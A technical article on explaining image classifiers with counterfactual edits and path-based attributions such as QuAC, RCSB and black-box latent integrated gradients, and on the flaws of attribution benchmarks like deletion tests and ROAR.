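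D-IG does clearly better than plain subtraction only on the synapses, where it scores 0.75 to subtraction's 0.63. A version based on DeepLIFT scores 0.79. These results are roughly what we would expect if the generator made few unnecessary changes to simple shapes and more to micrographs. Attribution therefore seems most useful when an edit includes unnecessary changes. The counterfactual version of Grad-CAM also beats plain subtraction on both artificial sets, but only by 0.05 and 0.04.

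The method also needs a cycle-GAN for every pair of classes, so six classes need 15 and 1,000 classes would need 499,500. The two classes in a pair must look fairly similar, since there is no sensible way to translate an image of a mouse into one of a tree. Images whose translation fails get no explanation, and leaving them out may bias any conclusion about the classes. A cycle-GAN may also learn only some of the differences between two classes, and the masks will then never show the others.

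### QuAC and the fruit fly's synapses

Funke Lab's *What's in a QuAC?* describes Quantitative Attributions with Counterfactuals (QuAC), a successor from the same research group. QuAC replaces the cycle-GANs with a StarGAN, a single generator that takes the desired class as an extra input. Finding a translation that the classifier assigns to that class sometimes takes several attempts. QuAC then tries 100 thresholds for each attribution method to find the smallest mask with the largest effect.

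QuAC also copies parts of the counterfactual into the real image, whereas DAC copies in the other direction. The final picture is therefore the original with a few changes, without the generator's other changes, such as a needlessly altered membrane.

The two directions answer different questions. Suppose an edit makes two changes, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each going from 0 to 1. If either change alone is enough for the new class, the score could be $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$. If the new class needs both, it could be $x_1x_2$. IG gives each change one half in both cases, and so does the Shapley value, but the hybrids differ:

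| The new class needs | Add one change to the original | Undo one change in the edited image |
|---|---|---|
| Either change | New class | Still the new class |
| Both changes | Still the old class | Old class |

Adding changes to the original input shows which ones are enough to flip the decision, and undoing them in the edited input shows which ones are necessary for the new decision. Running both tests takes only one more pass through the classifier, and together they distinguish two classifiers that get identical attributions.

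The Funke Lab sorted the synapse explanations by score and examined about a hundred of them. The edits between synapses that release acetylcholine and those that release dopamine changed the length of the synaptic cleft (the gap between the two cells), the densities on the receiving side, and the size of some vesicles, the sacs that store the neurotransmitter. In its paper on QuAC, the lab describes the visual differences as previously unknown. It also tested the method on artificial images of protein clumping in cells, where the differences between classes were known in advance.

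The classifier overwhelmingly labels the synapses of Kenyon cells, which help the fly process smells, as dopamine, although these cells release acetylcholine. The Funke Lab edited images of these synapses until the classifier gave the correct label, then annotated the changes in 100 high-scoring explanations. Three of the common changes matched differences the lab had already found between dopamine and acetylcholine synapses that the classifier labeled correctly. The lab concludes that Kenyon cell synapses do look dopaminergic, or at least look more like the dopamine examples in the training data than the acetylcholine ones.

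That is a plausible explanation of the error, but the evidence for it is partly circular because the same generator and classifier produced both sets of edits. If the generator always turns dopamine synapses into acetylcholine ones in the same way, the same features will appear whatever the Kenyon cells look like. One of those features, cleft length, can be checked independently. In flies, a longer cleft goes with more receiving cells, and biologists have mapped the connections of the fly's brain. Counting the partners of Kenyon cells and comparing them with the counts for the training examples would test the explanation without using either network.

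Eckstein and colleagues warn that their method can identify only correlations between features and labels. A hybrid shows that a change affected the classifier, since everything outside the mask stayed the same, but it doesn't show whether the feature has any causal connection with the neurotransmitter.

### Artifacts at pasted edges

Pasting part of one image into another can leave a visible seam, and the classifier may respond to the seam instead of the pasted content. Eckstein and colleagues reduce this risk by filling small gaps in the mask with a 10-pixel window, then blurring the mask with a Gaussian of standard deviation 11 pixels.

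The blur also has drawbacks. The synapse images are 128 pixels wide, and at the edge of a large region, a mask with this blur takes about 44 pixels to fall from 98% to 2%. Across those pixels, the hybrid mixes the two images, much like the cross-fades on IG's straight line. The problem is worse for small regions. Unless the mask is rescaled afterwards, a marked square 10 pixels wide would be copied at only about 12% strength, even at its centre. A low hybrid score for a small feature may therefore mean only that little of the feature was copied.

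A piece pasted from a generated counterfactual usually fits its surroundings, because the counterfactual lines up with the original. Two real photographs are harder to line up. In *Making Heads or Tails*, Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) replace regions of one photograph with regions from photographs of another class until the decision changes. They require both regions to show the same part, so that a bird's head replaces a head and not a wing. They also search several photographs of the other class at once, and find that this reduces the number of replacements needed.

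QuAC tries 100 thresholds with several attribution methods and picks the best of several hundred hybrids, which favours hybrids whose seams happen to push the score in the right direction. A simple control would be to have the generator reproduce the original without changing its class, then paste the same region from that copy into the original. If the score moves about as much as before, the content of the edit was not responsible.

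### Using attribution to decide where to edit

One can avoid pasting altogether by choosing the region first and editing only inside it. Sobieski and colleagues require the new image $x$ to satisfy

$$(1 - R)\odot x = (1 - R)\odot x^* ,$$

where $x^*$ is the original and $R$ is 1 inside the permitted region and 0 outside. For the jay that became a bulbul, one such edit changes only the head and another only the feathers. The branch and the copyright caption can't change in either.

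The RCSB system can choose the region from an IG map. Thresholding the map pixel by pixel gives scattered dots, so RCSB divides the image into square cells, adds up the absolute attributions in each, and keeps the cells with the highest totals until they cover a set share of the image. With cells 16 pixels wide and a share of 5%, the region for a photograph of a squirrel covers just the head.

A model trained to fill in missing parts of photographs then redraws the region, guided by the classifier's gradient. Early on, the region is mostly noise, which makes the classifier's gradients unreliable, so RCSB runs the classifier on the model's current estimate of the finished picture. It also smooths the gradients from step to step and starts from a partly noised version of the original content instead of an empty region.

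The attributions mean different things depending on whether IG runs before or after the edit. In DAC the edited image exists before IG runs, so it can serve as the baseline. In RCSB IG runs first, so the map explains the original prediction. It shows where the evidence for "squirrel" is, which may not be where evidence for another class would have to appear. In Disc-B, for example, changing which shape is missing may mean drawing a new shape on empty background.

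On photographs of zebras and sorrel horses, RCSB's edits had an FID between 8.0 and 13.0, compared with 33.1 for DVCE, the best of the earlier methods. FID is a statistical distance between the edited images and real ones, so lower is better. Some of the improvement is automatic, because everything outside the edited region is unchanged from the real photograph. With the other settings equal, reducing the region from 30% to 20% of the image lowered FID from 13.0 to 9.5.

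The flip rates are more informative about the role of attribution. Sobieski and colleagues also tried regions chosen without using the classifier. Some were outlines of the animal from a separate segmentation model, and others were irregular shapes that they assigned to the images at random.

| Permitted region | Zebra and sorrel | Cheetah and cougar | Egyptian and Persian cat |
|---|---|---|---|
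| Highest IG cells, 10% of the image | 94.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Highest IG cells, 30% of the image | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Outline of the animal | 98.9% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Random shape, 10–20% | 87.6% | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| Random shape, 20–30% | 92.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

Using IG to choose the region helps flip the decision, most visibly for zebras, where 10% of the image chosen by IG works better than a larger random shape. But a random shape is nearly always enough to flip it. A successful flip therefore shows that the classifier responds to what the editor drew in the region, but it is poor evidence that the region mattered to the original decision.

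### The zebra–sorrel ablation

*Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation* (Carlyn and colleagues, 2026) uses the editing process itself to find the region to edit. The first stage changes the image's latent code by gradient descent until the decision flips, for at most 25 steps, and sums the gradients along the way. Smoothing and thresholding these latent aggregated gradients (LAG) produces a mask. The second stage restarts the edit and changes only the part of the code inside the mask. The method needs no generative model other than the autoencoder.

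To compare masks, Carlyn and colleagues edited 100 zebra and sorrel photographs in several ways. The table also shows COUT, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher when a few changes account for the switch from one class to the other. LIG is the medXGAN formula that averages pixel gradients over a latent path.

| What the edit changes | Mask | FID | COUT | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | None | 82.7 | 0.51 | 99% |
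| Pixels | IG | 26.8 | 0.07 | 95% |
| Latent code | None | 70.1 | 0.56 | 100% |
| Latent code | IG | 60.2 | 0.53 | 100% |
| Latent code | LIG | 48.8 | 0.80 | 98% |
| Latent code | LAG, one step | 45.7 | 0.78 | 98% |
| Latent code | LAG | 48.6 | 0.81 | 99% |

For latent edits, masking with LIG or LAG brings the images much closer to real photographs and makes the edits sparser, with almost no drop in flip rate. LIG and LAG are indistinguishable here, differing by 0.2 in FID and by a single image in flip rate, and Sobieski and colleagues note that FID is sensitive to the number of images. LAG has the advantage of reusing gradients that the first stage has to compute anyway. Gradients from a single step do about as well as the full sum, so summing them over the steps seems to contribute little.

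Changing pixels under an IG mask gives the lowest FID in the table, 26.8, but it is one of the worst edits. Its COUT of 0.07 means that the changes are not concentrated where they would explain the new class, and Carlyn and colleagues describe pixel edits as full of artifacts and without semantic meaning. An image that stays close to a real photograph gets a good FID even if a person can learn nothing from the change.

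Carlyn and colleagues smooth the attribution map and threshold it at a fixed fraction of its range, and the resulting IG mask fails to localise the latent edit. This does not show that IG fails in general. They acknowledge that summing attributions in cells, as RCSB does, may work for IG. They object to cells because RCSB fixes the region's area in advance, while their threshold lets a large zebra have a larger mask than a small one.

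LAG also did well on a deletion test for the same two animals, scoring 0.05 against IG's 0.11, where lower is better. On photographs of 200 bird species, it scored 48.1, better than IG's 105.3 but worse than Grad-CAM's 41.6. On faces, RCSB's edits were often more realistic than LAG's. For smiles in the CelebA dataset, RCSB's FID was 3.0, compared with 9.8 for LAG.

A mask on the latent code is also less strict than a mask on pixels. The decoder computes each pixel from a neighbourhood of entries in the code, so pixels just outside the masked region can still change. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) likewise blends an edited foreground with a fixed background in latent space, using a mask from a visual explanation. This lets the diffusion model fit the new details to their surroundings, which helps reduce visible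 seams. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) computes its mask from gradients during the edit, so it doesn't need a separate first stage.

### Can the mask hide a relevant change?

Different edits can each be enough to change a classifier's decision, and the clearest examples come from RCSB. When Sobieski and colleagues drew the regions by hand, giving a cat a tiger's colouring on its paws alone made the classifier predict "tiger", and so did changing only the snout. The prediction for an Arctic fox changed to "red fox" when they edited its ears and muzzle, or its paws and stomach. Someone who sees only the snout edit will correctly conclude that the snout is enough, but may also wrongly conclude that the classifier recognises tigers by the snout alone.

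Restricting the edit to a mask can hide a serious fault in the classifier. For example, a smile classifier might respond to both the mouth and a watermark. If the mask covers the mouth, the edit will reshape the mouth, the decision will flip and the classifier will look sound. The watermark lies outside the mask, so it can't change or appear in the explanation. An unconstrained edit might have altered the watermark, and the difference map would then have given reason for suspicion.

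Small features are especially easy to lose when the mask comes from an attribution map. Suppose a watermark occupies four pixels with attributions of 0.5 each, and a 16×16 cell elsewhere contains 256 pixels of noise, half with attributions of 0.01 and half with −0.01. The noise adds nothing to the score, but its absolute values add up to 2.56, against 2.0 for the watermark, so the noisy cell enters the region first. Smoothing the map with a Gaussian filter can hide a small feature in a similar way.

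Nor can a local mask show a response to something spread over the whole picture, such as its lighting or colour balance.

Methods that edit first and apply the mask afterwards can check whether the mask left out important changes, because the full edit is still available. Suppose the original class has a probability of 0.95 for the original input and 0.05 after the full edit. Applying only the changes inside the mask lowers it to 0.15, so they seem to explain the decision almost completely. If applying only the changes outside the mask leaves the probability at 0.93, the mask has probably missed little. If it falls to 0.40, the mask has left out changes that, in a two-class problem, would almost certainly have flipped the decision by themselves.

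Region-constrained editing has no equally good check. One could forbid changes inside the region and ask for a new edit outside it, but the results with random shapes suggest that such an edit would nearly always succeed, because the generator can draw evidence for the new class almost anywhere. To find out why a particular edit changed the decision, it is therefore safer to keep the full edit and test both halves. Region constraints are better suited to a question chosen in advance, such as whether the snout alone is enough.

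## Attribution when only the classifier's outputs are available

Testing a hybrid image requires only the classifier's output, but IG, LIG and many editing methods also need its gradients. People who use a classifier through a web service can only send an image and receive a probability, so they can't compute the gradients.

In principle, one can estimate a gradient from outputs alone by changing each pixel value slightly in turn, running the classifier again, and dividing the change in score by the change in the pixel value. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, so each gradient needs that many extra runs, and a path integral needs a gradient at every image on the path. Sobieski and Biecek avoid this many runs when searching for an edit by working with a code of only 512 numbers. Their method produced the edited face with the altered hair clip.

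### Finding an edit from outputs alone

Their generator is the diffusion autoencoder by Preechakul and colleagues, which consists of two networks trained together. An encoder compresses the image $x$ into the 512 numbers that hold its content, the semantic code $z_{sem}$. A denoising network receives a noisy copy $x_t$, the noise level $t$ and the semantic code, and learns to predict the added noise $\epsilon$ by reducing

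$$\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\ t,\ z_{sem}) - \epsilon\| .$$

The network learns to rely on the semantic code for the content of the picture because that code is available at every step. Running a deterministic version of the denoising process backwards from the photograph gives $z_T$, the code for fine detail. Running it forwards again from both codes reproduces the photograph almost exactly.

The search for an edit starts from a single photograph, called the source image:

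1. Encode the source image and keep its $z_T$ fixed.
2. Add many random shifts to $z_{sem}$, each with a length of at most 4. Decode every shifted code and run the classifier on the result. Record the score and the LPIPS distance from the source image.
3. Train a small network, the proxy, to predict these two numbers from the shifted code.
4. Compute the gradient of the proxy's predicted loss, the score plus $\lambda$ times the distance, at the source image's code. The opposite of this gradient, scaled to length 1, is the direction $d$.
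5. To edit any other image, encode it and move its semantic code along $d$ by 128 evenly spaced distances between 0 and 3. Decode each code, run the classifier, and keep the image with the lowest loss.

The gradients come from the proxy, so the method needs only the classifier's outputs. For most values of $\lambda$, the loss stopped improving after about 8,000 shifted codes, and 1,000 gave nearly the same loss. With $\lambda$ at 2 or 4, the edits stayed too similar to the original to flip the decision, so Sobieski and Biecek set $\lambda$ to 1.

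The last step, a line search, uses the real classifier because the proxy is unreliable at the distances it covers. The search moves the code by up to 3 along a direction, while a random shift of length 4 in 512 dimensions typically moves it by only about 0.18 along any given direction.

A single direction computed from one source image flips the decision for most other images. The table also includes directions of greatest curvature in the predicted loss, computed from the proxy's second derivatives. Sobieski and Biecek use these directions, which are perpendicular to one another, to produce several different edits of the same image.

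| Images and class | Flip rate, gradient direction | Flip rate, best curvature direction |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ faces, age | 96.0% | 94.4% |
| CelebA-HQ faces, smile | 97.5% | 91.4% |
| Chest X-rays, lung opacity | 91.4% | 81.2% |
| Chest X-rays, pleural effusion | 91.1% | 86.3% |
| Chest X-rays, support devices | 89.4% | 78.7% |
| Chest X-rays, atelectasis | 78.3% | 99.2% |
| Chest X-rays, lung lesion | 74.7% | 55.2% |

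TiME, an earlier method that also uses only the classifier's outputs, reached 89.9% for age and 97.1% for smiles on the same faces. It needs the classifier's training data, whereas the new method used a generator trained on a different collection of faces.

The choice of source image hardly affects the flip rate, which averaged 96.4% for age across five source images, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But the resulting directions changed the skin, eyes and chin in noticeably different ways. Even a single direction altered the skin and mouth of one woman but mainly the upper lip of two men. Sobieski and Biecek suggest that the classifier associates moustaches with age.

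They conclude that the semantic code contains the classifier's inference process as global directions. The flip rates alone don't support such a strong claim. Preechakul and colleagues had already shown that moving along one direction can change the same attribute in every face, and a direction that removes smiles would flip the decision of any competent smile classifier. Comparing the classifier's direction with a smile direction learned from human labels would show how much of it is specific to the classifier.

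In another experiment, the method used a generator trained only on celebrity faces and changed a classifier's decision from "banjo" to "acoustic guitar" for 88% of the photographs. Many of these flips may come from distortions, since a generator of faces has presumably never learned to generate a guitar. Shrinking each photograph to 128 pixels for the generator and enlarging it again may also have contributed. Sobieski and Biecek, however, take the result as a sign that the method works even when the generator's training data are unrepresentative.

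The edits also have more side effects than edits from methods with access to gradients. For age, each edit changed an average of 4.5 facial attributes, as measured by a separate network, compared with between 1.5 and 2.1 for the gradient-based diffusion methods. With so many attributes changing at once, it is especially useful to know which changes moved the decision.

### Black-Box LIG

Sobieski and Biecek propose an attribution method for this purpose, Black-Box Latent Integrated Gradients (BB-LIG). They move along the direction $d$ until the classifier's probability is about zero, and use the resulting image $x'$ as the baseline. Decoding codes along the way gives $m$ images, $\tilde x^1$ to $\tilde x^m$. Pixel $i$ then gets

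$$\text{BB-LIG}_i = \frac{x_i - x'_i}{m-1}\sum_{k=1}^{m-1}\frac{f(\tilde x^{k+1}) - f(\tilde x^{k})}{\tilde x_i^{k+1} - \tilde x_i^{k}} ,$$

where any step that leaves the pixel unchanged contributes zero. This is the LIG formula with a fraction in place of each gradient. It needs only the scores of the images on the path, which the search for an edit produces anyway.

The paper's pseudocode doesn't match this equation. At each step it overwrites the pixel's value instead of adding to it, so only the last step affects the result. That step is next to the baseline, where the probability has almost stopped changing. Anyone who reimplements the method should follow the equation.

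For the smiling face, the BB-LIG map is brightest at the teeth and the tip of the nose and almost zero at the hair clip and the eyes. A version that fades the photograph in from a black baseline gives a map that Sobieski and Biecek call meaningless. They infer that standard IG doesn't convert easily to a black-box method. Their conference poster describes BB-LIG as "an effective mechanism for filtering out irrelevant changes", and they attribute the filtering to a finite-difference approximation of the gradient.

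### Concise maps can still be wrong

To support the claim about filtering, Sobieski and Biecek compared BB-LIG with the difference map on 128 images for each of nine combinations of dataset and class. They used three measures of how concise a map is:

- Sparseness is the Gini index of the absolute attributions, the statistic economists use for inequality of income. It is 0 when every pixel gets the same amount and close to 1 when a few pixels get nearly everything.
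- Complexity is the entropy $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is pixel $i$'s share of the total absolute attribution. It is lower when the attribution is concentrated in fewer pixels.
- Effective complexity is the share of pixels whose absolute attribution exceeds a small threshold, so lower is again more concise.

BB-LIG was more concise on every measure in all nine cases. The results for two of the X-ray classes were:

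| Measure | Lung lesion, BB-LIG | Lung lesion, difference map | Atelectasis, BB-LIG | Atelectasis, difference map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparseness (higher is more concise) | 0.757 | 0.533 | 0.852 | 0.560 |
| Complexity (lower is more concise) | 9.671 | 10.335 | 9.258 | 10.254 |
| Effective complexity (lower is more concise) | 0.658 | 0.970 | 0.544 | 0.950 |

A map that spread its attribution evenly over about 30,800 of the X-ray's 50,176 pixels would have an entropy of 10.335. An entropy of 9.671 corresponds to about 15,900 pixels. So BB-LIG roughly halves this area for lung lesions and reduces it even more for atelectasis.

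But all three measures need only the finished map, so they can't show whether the highlighted pixels matter to the classifier. A map that gave all the credit to one randomly chosen pixel would score extremely well on all three. Squaring the difference map also makes it more concise. In the invented smile classifier example, the hair clip, mouth and eyes changed by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Squaring these differences lowers the entropy from 0.99 to 0.74, but it raises the irrelevant hair clip's share from 55% to 73%.

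Sobieski and Biecek also report that BB-LIG gives a non-zero attribution to far fewer pixels than the difference map does. This is odd, because a pixel that differs between the two ends of the decoded path must have changed at some step. By the equation, its attribution is zero only if its fractions cancel or if the score stayed the same at every step where the pixel changed. Rounding or the overwriting in the pseudocode could produce the extra zeros.

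### What the formula computes

The fraction in BB-LIG looks like an estimate of a partial derivative, but a partial derivative requires every other pixel to stay fixed. On a latent path, thousands of pixels change in the same step. For a small step in which pixel $j$ changes by $\Delta x_j$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\Delta f}{\Delta x_i} \approx \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\,\frac{\Delta x_j}{\Delta x_i} .$$

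Only the first term on the right is due to pixel $i$. The sum contains the effects of all the other pixels, and the formula does not remove it.

On a straight path with even steps, the result is easy to work out. Each step changes pixel $i$ by $(x_i - x'_i)/(m-1)$, so dividing by that amount cancels the factor in front of the sum. What remains is

$$\text{BB-LIG}_i = \sum_{k=1}^{m-1}\bigl[f(\tilde x^{k+1}) - f(\tilde x^k)\bigr] = f(x) - f(x')$$

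for every pixel that changed. In the invented smile classifier, the mouth, hair clip and eyes contributed 3.0, 0 and −0.4 to a total of 2.6. BB-LIG on the straight line gives 2.6 to each of them.

This would explain the meaningless map from the black baseline. Apart from rounding errors, the formula should give every non-black pixel the same value, even if the classifier uses only one pixel. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether IG can work without gradients.

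On a curved path, the values differ between pixels because of how fast each pixel changes, not how the classifier uses them. In the earlier example with $G(z) = (z,\ z^2,\ z)$ and $f = x_1x_2$, the score on the path is $z^3$, which rises at the rate $3z^2$. With many small steps, BB-LIG divides this rate by each pixel's own rate of change, averages the result over the path, and multiplies it by the pixel's total change, which is 1. The table adds a fourth pixel, equal to $\sqrt z$, which the classifier ignores, as it does the third.

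| Pixel | Value on the path | Does the classifier use it? | BB-LIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $z$ | Yes | $\int_0^1 3z^2\,dz = 1$ |
| 2 | $z^2$ | Yes | $\int_0^1 \frac{3z^2}{2z}\,dz = 0.75$ |
| 3 | $z$ | No | $\int_0^1 3z^2\,dz = 1$ |
| 4 | $\sqrt z$ | No | $\int_0^1 6z^{2.5}\,dz \approx 1.71$ |

BB-LIG gives the unused third pixel the same attribution as the first pixel and a larger one than the second, and it gives the unused fourth pixel the largest of all. It therefore lacks the dummy property. LIG has its own faults, but it gives every unused pixel zero. BB-LIG also lacks completeness, because its first three attributions alone add up to 2.75, while the score rises by only 1.

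To see what the formula does measure, count the steps from the baseline towards the input. Let $\Delta f_k$ be the rise in score at step $k$, and let $w_k$ be the share of pixel $i$'s total change that happens in that step. Apart from reconstruction error, BB-LIG equals

$$\text{BB-LIG}_i = \sum_k \frac{\Delta f_k}{(m-1)\,w_k} ,$$

leaving out the steps in which the pixel doesn't move. The size of the pixel's change has dropped out, so two pixels that change in the same rhythm get the same value, even if one changes a hundred times as much. The value is high when the pixel moves only slightly during the steps in which the score rises fastest. This is why the fourth pixel comes first, as it does most of its moving early, before the score has begun to climb.

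This formula uses only the classifier's scores on the decoded images. A classifier that computes $x_3^3$ uses only the third pixel, but it has the same score as $x_1x_2$ on every image in the example, so BB-LIG gives both classifiers the same map. No other way of combining those scores could tell the two classifiers apart, because that requires at least one image in which the pixels don't all move together.

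BB-LIG also usually can't show evidence against the decision. If the score only rises from baseline to input and a pixel moves in only one direction, every term in the sum is positive or zero. A change to the eyes that pushed the score down would still get a positive attribution.

### Why the maps can look right

Pixels that never change get zero attribution, so a BB-LIG map can highlight only pixels that the edit changes. An edit that removes a smile mostly changes the mouth, so the map is likely to highlight the mouth regardless of what the classifier relies on.

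The formula also gives higher attributions to pixels that change steadily. Suppose the score rises evenly over 100 steps. A pixel that moves by the same amount in the same direction at each step gets the whole change in score. A pixel that moves by that amount up in 55 steps and down in 45 gets only 1% of the change in score. The lips may move steadily as a smile disappears, while the hair clip flickers slightly from one decoded image to the next. The hair clip would then be dark in the map even if the classifier depended on it.

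Rounding could have a similar effect. If software stores the decoded images with the usual 256 brightness levels, a pixel that changes by three levels in total changes in only three of the 100 steps and gets about 0.09% of the change in score. The map would then resemble a difference map with the faint changes removed, which would also explain its good results on the conciseness measures.

We can quickly check for these effects without rerunning the classifier by replacing its scores on the decoded images with numbers that rise evenly from the first score to the last, then recomputing the map. If the new map still highlights the teeth and the nose, the original map is no evidence that the classifier used them. If the map changes, that shows only that the result depended on when the score changed along the path.

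### Tests that would decide

The most direct test is to revert regions of the edited face separately, as with hybrid images. In the three-pixel example, setting the third pixel back to 0 leaves the score at 1, while resetting either of the other two lowers it to 0. A BB-LIG map can help in choosing which regions to try, but the test should also include changed regions that are dark on the map.

Another option is to estimate the path integral attributions themselves with more queries. Divide the image into regions, and at each step move only region $R$ to its place in the next decoded image:

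$$A_R \approx \sum_{k=1}^{m-1}\Bigl[f\bigl(\tilde x^k \text{ with region } R \text{ from } \tilde x^{k+1}\bigr) - f(\tilde x^k)\Bigr] ,$$

with the images now running from baseline to input. The other regions stay fixed during each comparison, and there is no division by tiny pixel changes. With ten steps, the three-pixel example gives $(0.285,\ 0.615,\ 0)$, and more steps bring the values closer to the exact answer of $(1/3,\ 2/3,\ 0)$.

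For a picture divided into 256 squares, 20 steps take about 5,100 classifier runs, fewer than the roughly 8,000 used for the proxy. The generator decodes only 21 images, and the rest are made by combining these. Neighbouring images on the path are nearly identical, so any seams should be fainter than in a hybrid of the original and the finished edit. Changing one region alone can still take the image off the data manifold.

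One can also vary a meaningful property instead of a region. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2026) does this, and pairs its estimates of how strongly a prediction responds with a hypothesis test. For the face, one could gradually open the mouth while leaving the hair clip unchanged, provided the editor can change one without the other.

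Some services return only the predicted class, without a probability. The score is then constant along the path except where the decision flips, so each region's attribution would depend almost entirely on that one step. Reverting one region at a time still shows which regions can restore the original class on their own, and reverting them in pairs can reveal changes that matter only in combination.

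## How attributions are tested, and what the tests show

Reverting regions of one edited face checks the attributions for that face. Researchers need to test many images to find out whether an attribution method works in general, but nobody knows the right attributions for most images.

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms in 2017 because a bad test result may come from the classifier, the attribution method or the test itself. One common test measures how much of the attribution falls inside a box drawn by a person around the object. In a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, IG also highlighted the leaf, which lowers the score. But the classifier may use leaves to recognise butterflies, in which case the attribution is correct and the low score comes from where the box was drawn.

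### Deletion and insertion

Deletion and insertion tests remove or reveal the highest-ranked pixels first. The score is the area under the curve of the class probability, so a good ranking gets a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Kim and colleagues published both scores in May 2026 for IG and several variants, including the latent-path methods Enhanced IG and Manifold IG. These are the results for the VGG16 network:

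| Method | Pets, insertion | Pets, deletion | ImageNet, insertion | ImageNet, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.517 | 0.111 | 0.275 | 0.087 |
| IG | 0.606 | 0.080 | 0.322 | 0.075 |
| Guided IG | 0.589 | 0.033 | 0.337 | 0.052 |
| IG² | 0.683 | 0.075 | 0.358 | 0.054 |
| Enhanced IG | 0.580 | 0.085 | 0.322 | 0.079 |
| Manifold IG | 0.566 | 0.081 | 0.290 | 0.072 |

IG beats gradient times input in every column, which supports averaging the gradient along a line. But some of the other methods rank differently on insertion than on deletion. On pets, Guided IG has by far the lowest deletion score, but IG does better on insertion. On ImageNet, Manifold IG is slightly better than IG on deletion and clearly worse on insertion.

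The main flaw of both tests is that removing pixels creates images unlike those the classifier was trained on. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of each ImageNet photograph's pixels with the average colour, and a ResNet-50 network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs with the same damage reached 63.5%. Most of the information was therefore still in the photographs, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on damaged ones. A ranking can do well in a deletion test simply because removing its top pixels makes the image too different from the training images for the classifier to work properly.

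Kim and colleagues argue that errors common to both tests cancel in DiffID, the insertion score minus the deletion score. They do cancel for a random ranking if both tests fill the gaps in the same way, because keeping a random 30% of the pixels is the same as removing a random 70%. For any other ranking, the two tests produce different kinds of images. For example, deletion may leave a background with a hole where a dog was, while insertion shows the dog on a blank background. The classifier may not react equally badly to both, so the errors may not cancel.

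### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called remove and retrain (ROAR), which gives the classifier a chance to get used to the damage:

1. Train a classifier and compute attributions for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the modified training images, and measure its accuracy on the modified test images.
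4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

If the highest-ranked pixels carried the information about the class, the new classifier should do badly. The table shows its accuracy with 90% of the pixels removed. Lower accuracy indicates a better attribution method.

| Ranking of pixels | ImageNet | Food dishes | Bird species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.7% | 84.5% | 66.7% |
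| Random | 63.5% | 68.4% | 38.1% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% | 69.6% | 44.3% |
| IG | 68.2% | 80.9% | 60.3% |
| Squared IG, averaged over noisy copies | 29.4% | 27.8% | 14.9% |

In a 2018 experiment on one network, Hooker and colleagues found that removing IG's top-ranked pixels reduced accuracy less than removing random ones, on all three datasets and at every level of removal. This result depends on how they used IG, which they computed with a black baseline and only 25 steps. Swain and Singhi later found that even 32 steps leave a completeness gap of more than a third on a different network.

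The treatment of negative attributions probably matters more. Pixels were ranked from the most positive attribution to the most negative, so the pixels left after 90% removal had the most negative attributions. Such pixels can be strong evidence against a class, and a new classifier can learn from them. When Hooker and colleagues squared the attributions before ranking, which ignores the sign, IG did slightly better than random, so it is fairer to describe IG as about as good as random than as worse.

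The last row of the table is harder to explain. Averaging squared attributions over 15 noisy copies of the image makes IG look excellent, and Hooker and colleagues left the reason to future work. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) offer the plausible explanation that blurry maps get better ROAR scores. They removed half of each image in a set of bird photographs and retrained. Accuracy was 71.0% when they removed scattered random pixels but 28.2% when they removed one random rectangle, although neither choice depended on a classifier. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a new network can fill in scattered gaps but not a large missing region such as the bird's head.

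Song and colleagues then blurred attribution maps before running the test. Blurring doesn't use the classifier, so it can't add information about the classifier. It still improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and 78 of 81 results on ROAD, a variant designed to reduce the side effects of removing pixels. The current version of their paper appeared in a workshop at a 2026 machine learning conference.

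The proof uses an extreme case in which each image has two pixels and the correct label always equals the first. A map that always ranks the first pixel higher gets a perfect ROAR score for every classifier, even one that uses only the second pixel. The underlying problem is that ROAR measures where the information is in the dataset, and the classifier it tests is not the one that produced the attributions.

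The mismatch can also make correct attributions look wrong. A smile classifier might rely entirely on a watermark in photographs where the mouth would work equally well. Correct attributions would pick out the watermark, but once it was removed, the new classifier would learn to use the mouth. Its accuracy would stay high, so the watermark would seem not to have mattered. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and test several levels of removal, so that a sudden drop in accuracy can show when the last of several redundant features has been removed. However, the drop doesn't show which of those features the original classifier used.

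Redundancy may also explain part of a result in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), which ran ROAR on small photographs. When pixels were removed in the order IG ranked them, accuracy held steady until 70% were gone.

### Randomising the classifier's weights

A less demanding test checks whether attributions depend on what the classifier has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from last to first, and recomputed the attributions after each layer. They also compared the attributions of a network trained on shuffled labels with those of one trained on the correct labels. A method whose attributions stay the same in these tests can't help anyone find faults in a classifier.

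IG's result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the attributions. The measure of similarity was rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. For absolute values, the correlation stayed high as more layers were randomised, and the outline of a bird remained visible in the map. With the signs kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

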